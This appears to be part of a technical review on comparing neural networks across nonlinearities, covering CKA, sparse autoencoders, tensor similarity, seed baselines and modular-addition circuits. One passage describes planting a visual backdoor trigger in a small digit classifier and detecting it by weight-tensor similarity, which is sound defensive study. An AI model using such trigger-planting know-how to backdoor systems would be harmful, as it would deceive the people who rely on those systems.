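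Such mixtures are probably common in trained networks. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each neuron takes part in several features, which is called superposition. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculate how much this lowers unit-matching scores, even when two networks have exactly the same features. If one network has a neuron for each feature and the other mixes n features equally in each neuron, the best correlations fall to 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two features and 0.58 for three. The score can fall further if both networks mix their features. For example, if a neuron in one network combines features 1 and 2 and a neuron in the other combines features 2 and 3, their correlation is only 0.5.

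### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), does not depend on the choice of axes. To compute it, run both networks on the same n inputs. Put the first network's activations in a matrix X, with one row per input and one column per unit, and the second network's in Y. Subtract each column's mean. The usual linear version is then

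CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M.

For each network, the dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs form a table that shows which inputs the network represents similarly. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two networks' tables. For n inputs, each table has n rows and n columns regardless of the network's width, and rotating a layer does not change its dot products.

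In the 45-degree example, with enough inputs, XᵀX and YᵀY are both n times the identity matrix, so each has norm n√2. YᵀX is n times a rotation matrix, so its squared norm is 2n². CKA is therefore 2n²/2n² = 1, whereas unit matching gave 0.71.

A high CKA score can hide large differences, because directions with high variance dominate it. Suppose two networks share one feature with variance 10, and each has a second feature with variance 1 that is unrelated to anything in the other network. Half of each network's features have no counterpart, but CKA is 100/101, about 0.99. Small samples also inflate the score. Two layers of independent random numbers have a CKA of about 0.5 if the number of inputs equals the number of units.

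### Where to make the comparison

Hidden units are a poor basis for comparing networks with different nonlinearities. A ReLU unit never goes below 0 and a GELU unit never goes below about −0.17, but a bilinear unit can take large values of either sign. Suppose a ReLU unit and a bilinear unit both depend only on z, the input's component along one direction, and z has a standard normal distribution. If the ReLU unit computes ReLU(z) and the bilinear unit computes z², their correlation is 0.48, while the correlation between ReLU(z) and GELU(z) is above 0.99. A poor match between the hidden units of a ReLU network and a bilinear one could therefore come entirely from the shapes of the two functions.

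Bilinear units also have no fixed sign. Reversing the signs of a unit's weights in W and in P leaves the network's output unchanged but turns a correlation of 1 into −1. The number of units often differs too. A gated layer has three matrices instead of two, so designers usually give it about two thirds as many hidden units to keep the number of weights equal.

Comparing the layers' inputs and outputs avoids most of these problems. In a transformer, a feedforward layer's input and output both have d entries, whatever happens in between, and other layers use the same kind of vector. If two layers receive equivalent inputs and produce equivalent outputs, they do the same job.

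They may do it in different ways, though, as the XOR networks did, so this comparison is safer but less informative. The choice of output to compare also matters. A transformer adds each layer's output to a running total, which contains much that the layer did not compute, such as the identity of the current word. Any two competent language models will represent the current word, so the layer's own contribution, before the model adds it to the total, is a better test of what the layer does.

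### Matching features from sparse autoencoders

CKA gives one score for a whole layer and does not show which features the networks share. To compare features, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each network's activations. An SAE computes

f = ReLU(Ex + b) and x̂ = Df + c

The list f has many more entries than x, but training keeps most of them at zero on any one input. The output x̂ approximates x. Each feature has an encoder direction, which is a row of E that determines when the feature is active, and a decoder direction, which is a column of D that the SAE adds to x̂ when the feature is active.

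If two SAEs read activations from the same network, we can match their features by the cosine similarity of their directions. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, find the best one-to-one pairing separately for encoder and decoder directions. They count a feature as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7.

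The share of features that count as matched depends heavily on the threshold. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on different amounts of text from the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE, 67% of the features learned from 5 million tokens had the same partner in both pairings, but only 2% also passed the threshold. With 50 million tokens, the figures were 83% and 29%. Many of the weaker matches may be spurious. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, an automated description of the first feature mentioned medical topics such as cancer, while its partner's mentioned mathematical expressions and code.

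Directions cannot be compared like this between two separately trained networks, because each network has its own coordinates and a feature that both represent will usually point in unrelated directions. Researchers instead run both networks on the same text and correlate the activations of their SAE features. This works for any pair of nonlinearities, but different features can correlate because they are active on many of the same inputs, a weakness that Olah and colleagues also saw in correlations between neurons. Rare features are also hard to match, because even a large sample of text contains few examples of them.

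Another option is to train one dictionary on both networks. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) describe such a dictionary, the crosscoder, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder computes one list of features from both networks' activations and uses a separate set of decoder directions to reconstruct each network:

f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + b), x̂₁ = D₁f + c₁, x̂₂ = D₂f + c₂

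A crosscoder's features need no matching afterwards, because each one has a decoder direction for each network. If both directions are long, the networks share the feature, and if one has length close to zero, the feature belongs only to the other network. But the training penalty on decoder length can shrink a weak direction to zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this made some shared features look exclusive to one model. A crosscoder could therefore exaggerate the differences between a bilinear network and a standard one.

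### Comparing polynomial networks by their weights

All of these measures depend on which inputs the researcher chooses. For polynomial networks, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose tensor similarity, which needs no data.

The method first describes the whole network with one array of numbers, the weight tensor. Adding an extra entry, fixed at 1, to the input x accounts for any biases. Each output of a network of degree n is then a weighted sum of products of n input entries, and the weight tensor holds these weights. For a single bilinear layer, n is 2 and the weight tensor is the stack of interaction matrices.

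As with the interaction matrix, many arrays can describe the same function, but symmetrising the tensor (averaging each weight over all orderings of its factors) leaves exactly one for each polynomial. If A and B are the symmetrised tensors of two networks, their similarity is

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / √(⟨A, A⟩⟨B, B⟩)

This is a cosine similarity, and it requires a rule for multiplying two tensors. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use what they call the Gaussian metric, which sets ⟨A, B⟩ to the average dot product of the two networks' outputs when the inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The average has an exact formula in terms of the weights, so nobody has to run the networks. For one output of two bilinear layers without biases, with interaction matrices Q and R, it is

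⟨Q, R⟩ = 2 tr(QR) + tr(Q)tr(R)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The one-unit and two-unit bilinear networks for XOR, which share an interaction matrix, have a similarity of 1. Networks that compute (a − b)² and (a + b)² have a similarity of 1/3. It is above zero because neither output is ever negative.

The similarity equals 1 exactly when the two networks compute the same function, up to a positive constant factor. This follows because polynomials and symmetrised tensors correspond one-to-one and, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, two tensors have a cosine similarity of 1 only when one is a positive multiple of the other.

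The guarantee is weaker for deep networks. Their full tensors are too large to build, so the algorithm symmetrises one layer at a time, which doesn't remove every ambiguity. One network might square x₁ and x₂ and then multiply the squares, while another multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then squares the product. Both compute x₁²x₂², but a hand calculation with this algorithm gives a similarity of 0. A low score between deep networks may therefore reflect a different order of operations rather than a different function.

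### The backdoor test

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether tensor similarity can detect a change that ordinary data does not reveal. They trained a network with one bilinear layer to read house numbers in photographs, then continued training with 10% of the images stamped with a small black diamond and labeled "9". The network learned this backdoor, answering "9" in 96% of cases when the stamp was present. Its accuracy on clean images was still 85% in training and 81% in testing.

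Versions of the network were saved before and after the backdoor, and every pair was compared. The table shows how much more similar versions from the same period were than versions from different periods, so a larger number is a clearer sign of the change.

| Measure | Difference in similarity |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
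| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output "9" only | 0.43 |

Outputs on stamped images gave the clearest sign of the change, but this method requires knowing what the stamp looks like. Without that knowledge, tensor similarity did best, and it also showed which digit the change affected. The test used one small network at different stages of training, so it doesn't show how well tensor similarity compares networks with different seeds.

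Doing without data also has a drawback, because tensor similarity counts weights that never matter in practice. In another experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained small bilinear networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, drawn from nine different distributions. For eight distributions, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of the networks' outputs. For the ninth, where the last number was always −10, the correlation was 0.61. The networks had learned never to choose that number, so many of their weights had no effect on the answer.

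The main limitation of tensor similarity for comparing nonlinearities is that both networks must be polynomials. A network with ReLU, GELU or SwiGLU layers has no finite weight tensor, so tensor similarity cannot compare it with a bilinear one. A polynomial approximation of the non-polynomial network could be compared, but the result would describe the approximation, which may leave out units that rarely fire. Tensor similarity can therefore only measure differences between polynomial networks, such as those started from different seeds.

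### How much neurons and layers differ between seeds

Li and colleagues trained four AlexNet-style networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, starting from different random weights. Their accuracies were almost identical, between 58.65% and 58.84%. In the first layer, some units had nearly perfect partners in another network, with correlations close to 1, while the worst-matched units had no partner with a correlation above about 0.3. On average, agreement was best in the first layer and worst in the fourth. Mutual information, which can detect relationships that correlation misses, gave much the same result.

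Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, matched groups of neurons instead of single neurons. Two groups match if every neuron in each is approximately a weighted sum of the neurons in the other, so a rotation between them doesn't prevent a match. Their score is the share of neurons in the largest matching groups. Between networks that differed only in seed, the score was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. Layers near the output sometimes scored higher, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the networks' accuracy, reasoning that two networks that give nearly the same answers must have similar layers just before the output.

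Kornblith and colleagues got a more encouraging result with CKA. They trained ten image classifiers from different seeds, took a layer from one and looked for the most similar layer in another. About 99% of the time, the most similar layer was the one at the same depth, so the networks must have had something in common.

The two results are compatible because the measures treat partial agreement differently. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, a neuron either matches or does not, and removing one that fails can cause others to fail because their weighted sums can no longer include it. CKA counts partial agreement and gives little weight to low-variance directions. Wang and colleagues asked whether their networks had learned different representations or whether they had used the wrong measure.

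Few individual neurons match between language models trained from different seeds. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) correlated neurons across five GPT-2 models that differed in seed, using 100 million tokens of text. Only 1% to 5% of neurons correlated clearly more strongly with their best matches than with random mixtures of neurons. If a neuron-by-neuron comparison of a GELU model with a bilinear one found no match for 97% of neurons, that would therefore not show that the nonlinearity matters, because two GELU models with different seeds could match just as poorly.

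Longon and colleagues' experiments suggest that superposition explains part of this. They trained pairs of toy networks to represent 64 known features with 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in a pair shared many features but distributed them differently across neurons, so almost no neuron had a partner with similar weights (the best similarities were mostly below 0.5). Matching SAE features instead of neurons raised agreement sharply for the 16-neuron and 32-neuron networks but lowered it for the 8-neuron networks, perhaps because these could represent few features and did not represent the same ones.

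Results on real image classifiers were mixed. Between two vision transformers with different seeds, SAE features matched better than neurons in both layers tested. Between two ResNet50 networks, SAE features matched better than neurons in a late layer but worse in a middle one. Longon and colleagues suggest the middle layer has less superposition, so the SAE's errors outweigh its benefits. They also acknowledge that an SAE might create new features that happen to match, instead of recovering ones the network uses.

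The eigenvectors of bilinear networks can be compared directly across seeds, which gives these networks their own baseline for agreement between runs. Pearce and colleagues trained bilinear classifiers of handwritten digits five times at each of several sizes. For each digit, they compared the top eigenvector, the one that contributes most to the output, across runs. The average cosine similarity was between 0.8 and 0.9 and generally rose with network size. This agreement is much higher than in most of the neuron comparisons, but the task is far easier and the figure covers only the top eigenvectors. The rotation problem can also affect comparisons of lower-ranked eigenvectors. If two eigenvalues are almost equal, a small change in the weights can rotate their eigenvectors into each other without much effect on the output.

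Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues report a second sign of consistency between bilinear networks. They recorded how one network's weight tensor changed when it learned to recognise the digit 9, then compared this change with the tensor of another network, trained from a different seed on different images. The similarity rose when the second network learned the digit, fell when further training made it forget, and rose again when it relearned the digit.

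There is no equivalent of either result for ReLU networks, so it is unclear whether bilinear networks are more consistent across seeds. Researchers could test this by comparing different seeds within each kind of network, using the same activation-based measure for both.

### How much SAE features differ between seeds

Comparing SAE features adds a second source of randomness, because an SAE also starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations of the same language model, changing only the SAE's seed. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on one feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared between seeds. The rest cannot reflect differences in what the language model had learned, because the model was the same.

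The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that often fewer than half of the features remain the same across seeds. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary. The amount of training data probably matters too, because agreement rose quickly with data in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments may overstate the agreement between seeds, because in two of their three example pairs, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries. With thousands of features, that would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same random weights.

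*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests that the variation may arise because many unstable features lie in a small subspace that every SAE finds, but each SAE learns different axes within it. A test with artificial data shows that this can happen. The data contained 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly but not the 20 in the plane, although they partly agreed on the plane itself.

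This is the same 45-degree problem that SAEs were supposed to remove. If the explanation holds for real models, a one-to-one comparison of SAE features will understate how much two networks share, and comparing subspaces would be fairer. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary of this work, the unstable features contribute little to reconstructing activations or predicting text, so failing to match them may matter less than their number suggests.

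### Circuits have no seed baseline yet

Agreement between circuits matters most for carrying a mechanism from one network to another, but researchers have measured it least. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied how consistent circuits are across inputs to the same language model. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much every component contributed to the answer and kept the top 10%. They defined the task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the examples.

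The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the circuit for each example when the components were attention heads and whole feedforward layers, but only 3.9% when they were individual neurons. The higher figure is weak evidence of a task-specific circuit, because the circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same feedforward layers. Disabling another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own, with an average gap of 0.7 percentage points.

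The extraction method also had a large effect. Li and Subramani used two methods to find circuits for the same task in the same model, and the two circuits shared only 23% of their combined components. Circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks overlapped by 56%.

These comparisons were between inputs, tasks or methods, not seeds, but they show why a comparison of circuits across nonlinearities would be hard to interpret. Coarse circuits would probably match in any two language models of the same design, whatever their mechanisms, while neuron-level circuits would probably not match, since they barely match between two examples in one model.

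### What counts as a difference between nonlinearities

A fair test of whether the nonlinearity matters needs several networks of each kind, trained from different seeds on the same data to about the same performance. The test then compares the similarity between a ReLU network and a bilinear one with the similarity between two ReLU networks and between two bilinear ones. Both baselines are necessary because one kind of network may vary more between seeds than the other. If the comparison uses SAEs, it also needs several SAEs for each network.

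For example, suppose that 30% of features match between two SAEs on the same network, 25% between two ReLU networks with different seeds, and 24% between a ReLU network and a bilinear one. The nonlinearity would then account for at most about one percentage point of the 76% of features without a match in the last comparison. If only 10% matched between the ReLU network and the bilinear one, the nonlinearity would have a substantial effect. All three figures must come from the same matching method, so Paulo and Belrose's 30%, which comes from matching directions within one network, can't be the baseline for a study that matches activations across networks.

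A high similarity score also needs a check. If CKA is 0.99 both within each kind of network and between the two kinds, the two kinds may be alike, or a few high-variance directions may be hiding their differences. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows whether the measure can give a low score on the same data.

A difference between networks with different nonlinearities counts as an effect of the nonlinearity only if it is larger than the differences produced by changing the random seed of the network or of any SAE used to compare them.

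## Do they find the same algorithm when the right answer is known?

Small tasks with known solutions make circuits easier to compare, because researchers can work out in advance which algorithms solve the task and look for them in the weights. The most studied of these tasks is modular addition, which means adding numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On a clock face, p = 12, so 10 + 3 = 1.

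ReLU networks and polynomial networks both learn to solve this task by placing the numbers on circles and adding their angles. The networks differ in how many circles they use and in how closely each hidden unit is tied to one circle. Most of these differences could come from the loss function, the penalty on large weights or the attention layer, so they are poor evidence about the effect of the nonlinearity.

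### Adding numbers as angles

Put each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the numbers 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. The position of a has the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and two identities from school trigonometry give the position of a + b:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

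The remainder takes care of itself, because adding p to a number moves it through k full turns and back to the same place.

The network must then give each possible answer c a score, or logit, and the highest score is its answer. A suitable score is

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This equals 1 when c is correct and is smaller otherwise. For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the output weights can store them. The only nonlinear step is therefore computing the four products in the first two identities.

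Take p = 5 and k = 1, so that neighbouring numbers are 72 degrees apart, and add 3 and 4. The coordinates are (−0.81, −0.59) for 3 and (0.31, −0.95) for 4. The first identity gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, and the second gives (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59. These are the coordinates of 2, the correct answer. The scores for each possible answer are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
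|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer, but the wrong answers 1 and 3 also get positive scores. Frequency 2 puts the numbers around the circle in a different order, so 0 and 4 get the second-best scores instead. With both frequencies, all the wrong answers get the same low score. There are only two frequencies for p = 5, because higher ones repeat these two.

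For larger p, one frequency is barely enough. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with p = 113. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the scores from the two frequencies clearly separates it from the correct answer.

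### How each nonlinearity supplies the products

The simplest networks for this task receive each number as a list of p entries, with a 1 in the number's position and 0 elsewhere. A hidden unit can then have any weight for each number, including cos(wa) for the number a.

A bilinear unit can multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb) directly, so four units supply the four products for one frequency. Units that square their input can build products through the polarization identity, and four of them give the cosine of w(a+b):

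4cos(w(a+b)) = (cos wa + cos wb)² − (cos wa − cos wb)² − (sin wa + sin wb)² + (sin wa − sin wb)²

For 3 + 4 with p = 5, the right-hand side is 0.25 − 1.25 − 2.37 + 0.13 = −3.24, which is four times −0.81. Another four units give the sine, making eight per frequency. A network of squaring units is a special case of a bilinear network, with W and V equal. The two networks are even closer here, because the four squares above are also the eigenvector decomposition of the bilinear layer's interaction matrix for the answer 0.

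ReLU does not multiply, but it produces the same wave in another way. The sum cos(wa) + cos(wb) equals 2cos(w(a−b)/2)cos(w(a+b)/2). The even part of ReLU(z) is |z|/2, so a ReLU unit that receives this sum has the even part

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × |cos(w(a+b)/2)|

The second factor is a sum of waves, 0.64 + 0.42cos(w(a+b)) − 0.08cos(2w(a+b)) and so on. The largest wave, cos(w(a+b)), is the one the network needs. Squaring cos(wa) + cos(wb) gives 2cos²(w(a−b)/2) × (1 + cos(w(a+b))), which contains the same wave. The two nonlinearities therefore give nearly the same result. The main difference is that the wave's strength varies with |cos(w(a−b)/2)| for ReLU and with its square for a squaring unit.

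### What researchers found in trained networks

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU units on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers for p = 113. The weights that turn the hidden units' outputs into logits were concentrated on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The input weights also contained a sixth frequency, which later parts of the network did not use significantly. A weighted sum of cos(w(a+b−c)) over the five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

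The ReLU units also behaved much like quadratic ones. For 433 of the 512 units, a degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the unit's output. When Nanda and colleagues replaced these 433 units with their polynomials, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. When they kept only the parts of each polynomial that correspond to cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), the loss fell by 77%. The parts of ReLU that differ from a quadratic were therefore mostly noise for this task.

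This is the best evidence that a standard network can contain a polynomial mechanism, but the ReLU units did not do all of the multiplying. Two of the four attention heads also computed approximate products of sines and cosines. An attention head multiplies the values it reads by attention weights, and here those weights were almost linear in the attention scores. Replacing the softmax with a linear function slightly lowered the loss. A ReLU network without attention is therefore a cleaner comparison with a polynomial network.

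Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, studied two-layer networks without attention and derived weights that solve the task with squaring units. Each unit has one frequency and three phases, which are shifts of its waves. Its weights are cos(wa + φ₁) for the first number, cos(wb + φ₂) for the second and cos(wc + φ₃) for the answer. The unit contributes to the correct answer when

φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃

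The phases can otherwise be random, because the unwanted waves largely cancel in a wide layer. The four-square formula is a case of the same rule, in which every minus sign is a shift of half a turn. Gromov also trained networks with p = 97, using both plain gradient descent and AdamW, a common variant, and found periodic weights in both cases, with phases that approximately followed this rule.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, explain why training leads to these weights when others would also work. Their explanation uses the margin, which is the smallest gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one across all examples. For a network with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) squaring units, they prove that the weights with the largest margin for their size always have Gromov's form. Each unit has a single frequency, the phases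 follow the rule, and every frequency appears. The minimum width provides eight units for each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies, as in the four-square construction.

The theorem covers only squaring units, but Morwani and colleagues also trained a ReLU network without attention on the same task, with p = 71. Like the squaring network, it learned units devoted mainly to one frequency. The strongest frequency's share of the power in a unit's input weights was almost exactly 1 for every squaring unit and near 0.9 for most ReLU units. Neither network showed this pattern at initialisation.

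That small difference could come from training, because the two networks had different penalties on large weights. Morwani and colleagues chose the squaring network's penalty to match their theorem. They also show that a squaring network can fit all the data with weights that are not concentrated on any frequency, so the concentration comes from training rather than from the algebra of the layer.

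The evidence for a true bilinear layer is less detailed. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained one on p = 113, using 60% of the pairs, and report that its weights settled into particular Fourier frequencies. They used the network to test whether tensor similarity could track changes during training, so they did not check the phases or trace the circuit. Gromov's rule probably applies, since a bilinear layer can reproduce a squaring layer exactly, but nobody in this line of work has confirmed it.

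The networks also follow a similar course in training. Most show grokking, a jump in accuracy on unseen examples long after accuracy on the training examples reaches 100%. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the Fourier circuit formed gradually before the jump, and weight decay then removed what the network had memorised. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues found that their bilinear layer kept reorganising after the jump, and its frequencies became stable only near the end of training. In theoretical work on squaring networks, *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes training as a series of steps that each add one Fourier feature. It also notes that there is still no precise explanation of why these features emerge.

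### Why the number of frequencies varies

The largest visible difference between these networks is how many frequencies they use.

| Network | p | Nonlinearity | Objective in training | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Nanda and colleagues) | 113 | ReLU, attention | loss plus weight decay | 5 of 56 |
| Two layers (Gromov) | 97 | squaring | squared error | all 48 |
| One hidden layer (Morwani and colleagues) | 71 | squaring | cross-entropy plus a cubic penalty | all 35 |
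| One bilinear layer (Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues) | 113 | bilinear | loss plus weight decay | particular ones |

The squaring and ReLU networks also differ in their loss and penalty, and those differences are enough to explain why squaring networks seem to use every frequency and ReLU networks only a few.

Gromov's networks minimised squared error, with a target of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other. As the table for p = 5 shows, the wrong answers get equal scores only when every frequency is present, so squared error requires the full set. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, only requires the correct answer to score well above the rest, which a few frequencies can achieve.

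The penalty matters because a squaring unit's output grows faster than the sum of its squared weights. Doubling all the unit's weights, including its output weights, multiplies its output by eight but the sum of its squared weights by only four. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises squared weights, therefore favours a few large units over many small ones, and probably a few frequencies over many. Morwani and colleagues' penalty grows with the cube of a unit's size, which removes this preference. Their result that every frequency appears may therefore not hold for a squaring network with ordinary weight decay.

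By the same calculation, weight decay does not favor a few large components in a two-layer ReLU network, since doubling a unit's weights multiplies both its output and the penalty by four. It does favor them in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, because the output depends on a longer chain of weight matrices. The bilinear layer was also trained with weight decay, and it had only 64 hidden units, which at four units per frequency is enough for 16 of the 56 frequencies.

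Changing only the random seed also changes the frequencies. Nanda and colleagues trained four more transformers with the same setup, and each used three or four frequencies:

| Network | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Of the ten pairs of networks, seven share no frequencies and three share exactly one. A bilinear network and a ReLU network with no shared frequencies would therefore differ no more in their frequencies than two ReLU networks normally do.

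There is also a good argument for not requiring the frequencies to match. When p is prime, multiplying every number by a constant r (and taking the remainder) turns frequency k into frequency rk and leaves addition intact, because r(a + b) = ra + rb. A circuit at frequency 14 is therefore the same as one at frequency 35 with the numbers renamed. No frequency suits the task better than any other, so which ones a network uses probably depends mostly on its random starting weights.

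### The same weights with different nonlinearities

Gromov also tested the effect of changing only the nonlinearity, by taking the weights he had derived for squaring units and replacing the square with ReLU or GELU. The networks still solved modular addition, but they needed more hidden units to reach 100% accuracy, and GELU needed a very large number. He had no proof of why this works and offered the measured accuracies as evidence.

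The formula for ReLU units given above suggests an explanation. With Gromov's random phases, the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| becomes |cos(w(a−b)/2 + (φ₁−φ₂)/2)|. Over many units, this factor averages to 2/π for any a and b, so the dependence on a − b disappears. The remaining unwanted waves have random phases and also average out. A wide enough ReLU layer therefore gives logits proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), as a squaring layer does. The linear half of ReLU adds only noise, which is one reason to expect a ReLU layer to need more units than a squaring layer. GELU is almost linear for small inputs, so the noise would be worse if the inputs to its units were small.

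*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes the Fourier solution as exact for quadratic activations, while with ReLU it is only approximate at any finite width. Still, the same weights can carry out the same algorithm under three nonlinearities, which is a stronger result than showing that each layer could express some solution. But the weights were set by hand, so the test does not show that a GELU network would learn them. *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) does vary the activation in training, but only within the quadratic family, comparing x² with bx + ax².

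### Clocks and pizzas

Two ReLU networks can solve modular addition in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59, one with normal attention and one with constant attention, which averaged the vectors for the two numbers before the ReLU layer. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, but they used the circles differently.

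The network with normal attention added angles, as described above, and Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. The network with constant attention worked with the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For any given answer, these midpoints all lie on a line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to. Lines through the centre divide the disc into slices, hence the name pizza. The two algorithms produce different logits:

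Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The pizza algorithm works poorly for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by combining several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. Its accuracy was 32.8% with only one circle left in its embeddings. With three, it reached 91.4%, compared with 100% for the clock network.

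Zhong and colleagues ran two tests to check which algorithm each network used. First, they compared how each logit responded to small changes in the two inputs. The pizza formula requires these responses to be symmetric, and their cosine similarity was 99% in the averaging network and 33% in the other network. Second, they isolated individual circles in the averaging network. There, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

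They attribute the difference to the operations each algorithm requires. The clock algorithm requires multiplication, which attention can supply, while the pizza algorithm requires only an absolute value, which is easy to build from ReLU units. If they are right, a bilinear network should tend to learn the clock algorithm, because its units multiply.

But the algebra suggests that the averaging matters more than the missing multiplication. If a network averages the two numbers before its hidden layer, each unit has to use the same phase for both, so the factor that depends on a − b can't average out, whatever the nonlinearity. With ReLU this factor is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, as in the pizza formula. With squaring units it would be cos²(w(a−b)/2), and a network using a single circle still couldn't tell pairs of opposite points apart, because their average is always zero. Gromov's ReLU networks have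 separate weights for each number and produce clock-like logits without attention. The nonlinearity would then affect the exact shape of the logits but not whether they depend on the distance between the numbers.

This also fits Morwani and colleagues' theorem. In their best squaring network, every pair of numbers has the same margin, whereas the pizza formula gives smaller margins to pairs that are nearly opposite. Their network can avoid this problem because it has separate weights for the two numbers. A direct test would be to train ReLU and bilinear layers, each with and without averaging. Zhong and colleagues' measures would work on all four networks, since they require only logits and gradients.

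The clock and the pizza therefore show that networks can learn different algorithms for the same task, but the nonlinearity does not explain this difference, because both networks used ReLU. Zhong and colleagues varied the attention instead. They also report sharp transitions between the algorithms as the width changes, and some networks that did not use circles. Someone comparing nonlinearities who also changed the width could easily mistake one effect for the other.

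### One abstract algorithm?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that, at a more abstract level, clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under the exact theorem, for example, you can identify any whole number from 0 to 14 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. Neither remainder is enough alone, but each rules out most of the possibilities.

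The number 59 is prime, so it has no exact divisors to use in this way. But a wave of frequency 15 repeats every 59/15 ≈ 3.93 steps, so a unit that responds strongly to a also responds strongly to a + 4 and a − 4. Its response gives roughly the same information as a remainder after division by 4. Other frequencies give other approximate remainders, and adding the scores from the different frequencies identifies the answer. The paper analysed a clock transformer and a pizza transformer from Zhong and colleagues and found this pattern in both. After a remapping, the pizza units looked identical to a simpler kind of unit.

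If this description is right, it should also cover squaring and bilinear networks, because their units also respond to waves of a single frequency and their outputs also add several frequencies. This would be the strongest form of universality across nonlinearities that the evidence supports. However, the description fits these networks partly because it leaves a lot out. It treats the clock and the pizza as the same, although they give different logits and do poorly on different inputs. That difference matters for predicting which inputs a network will get wrong, but the description may be enough for someone who wants to know what kind of structure to look for in an unfamiliar network.

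### A direct comparison of three nonlinearities

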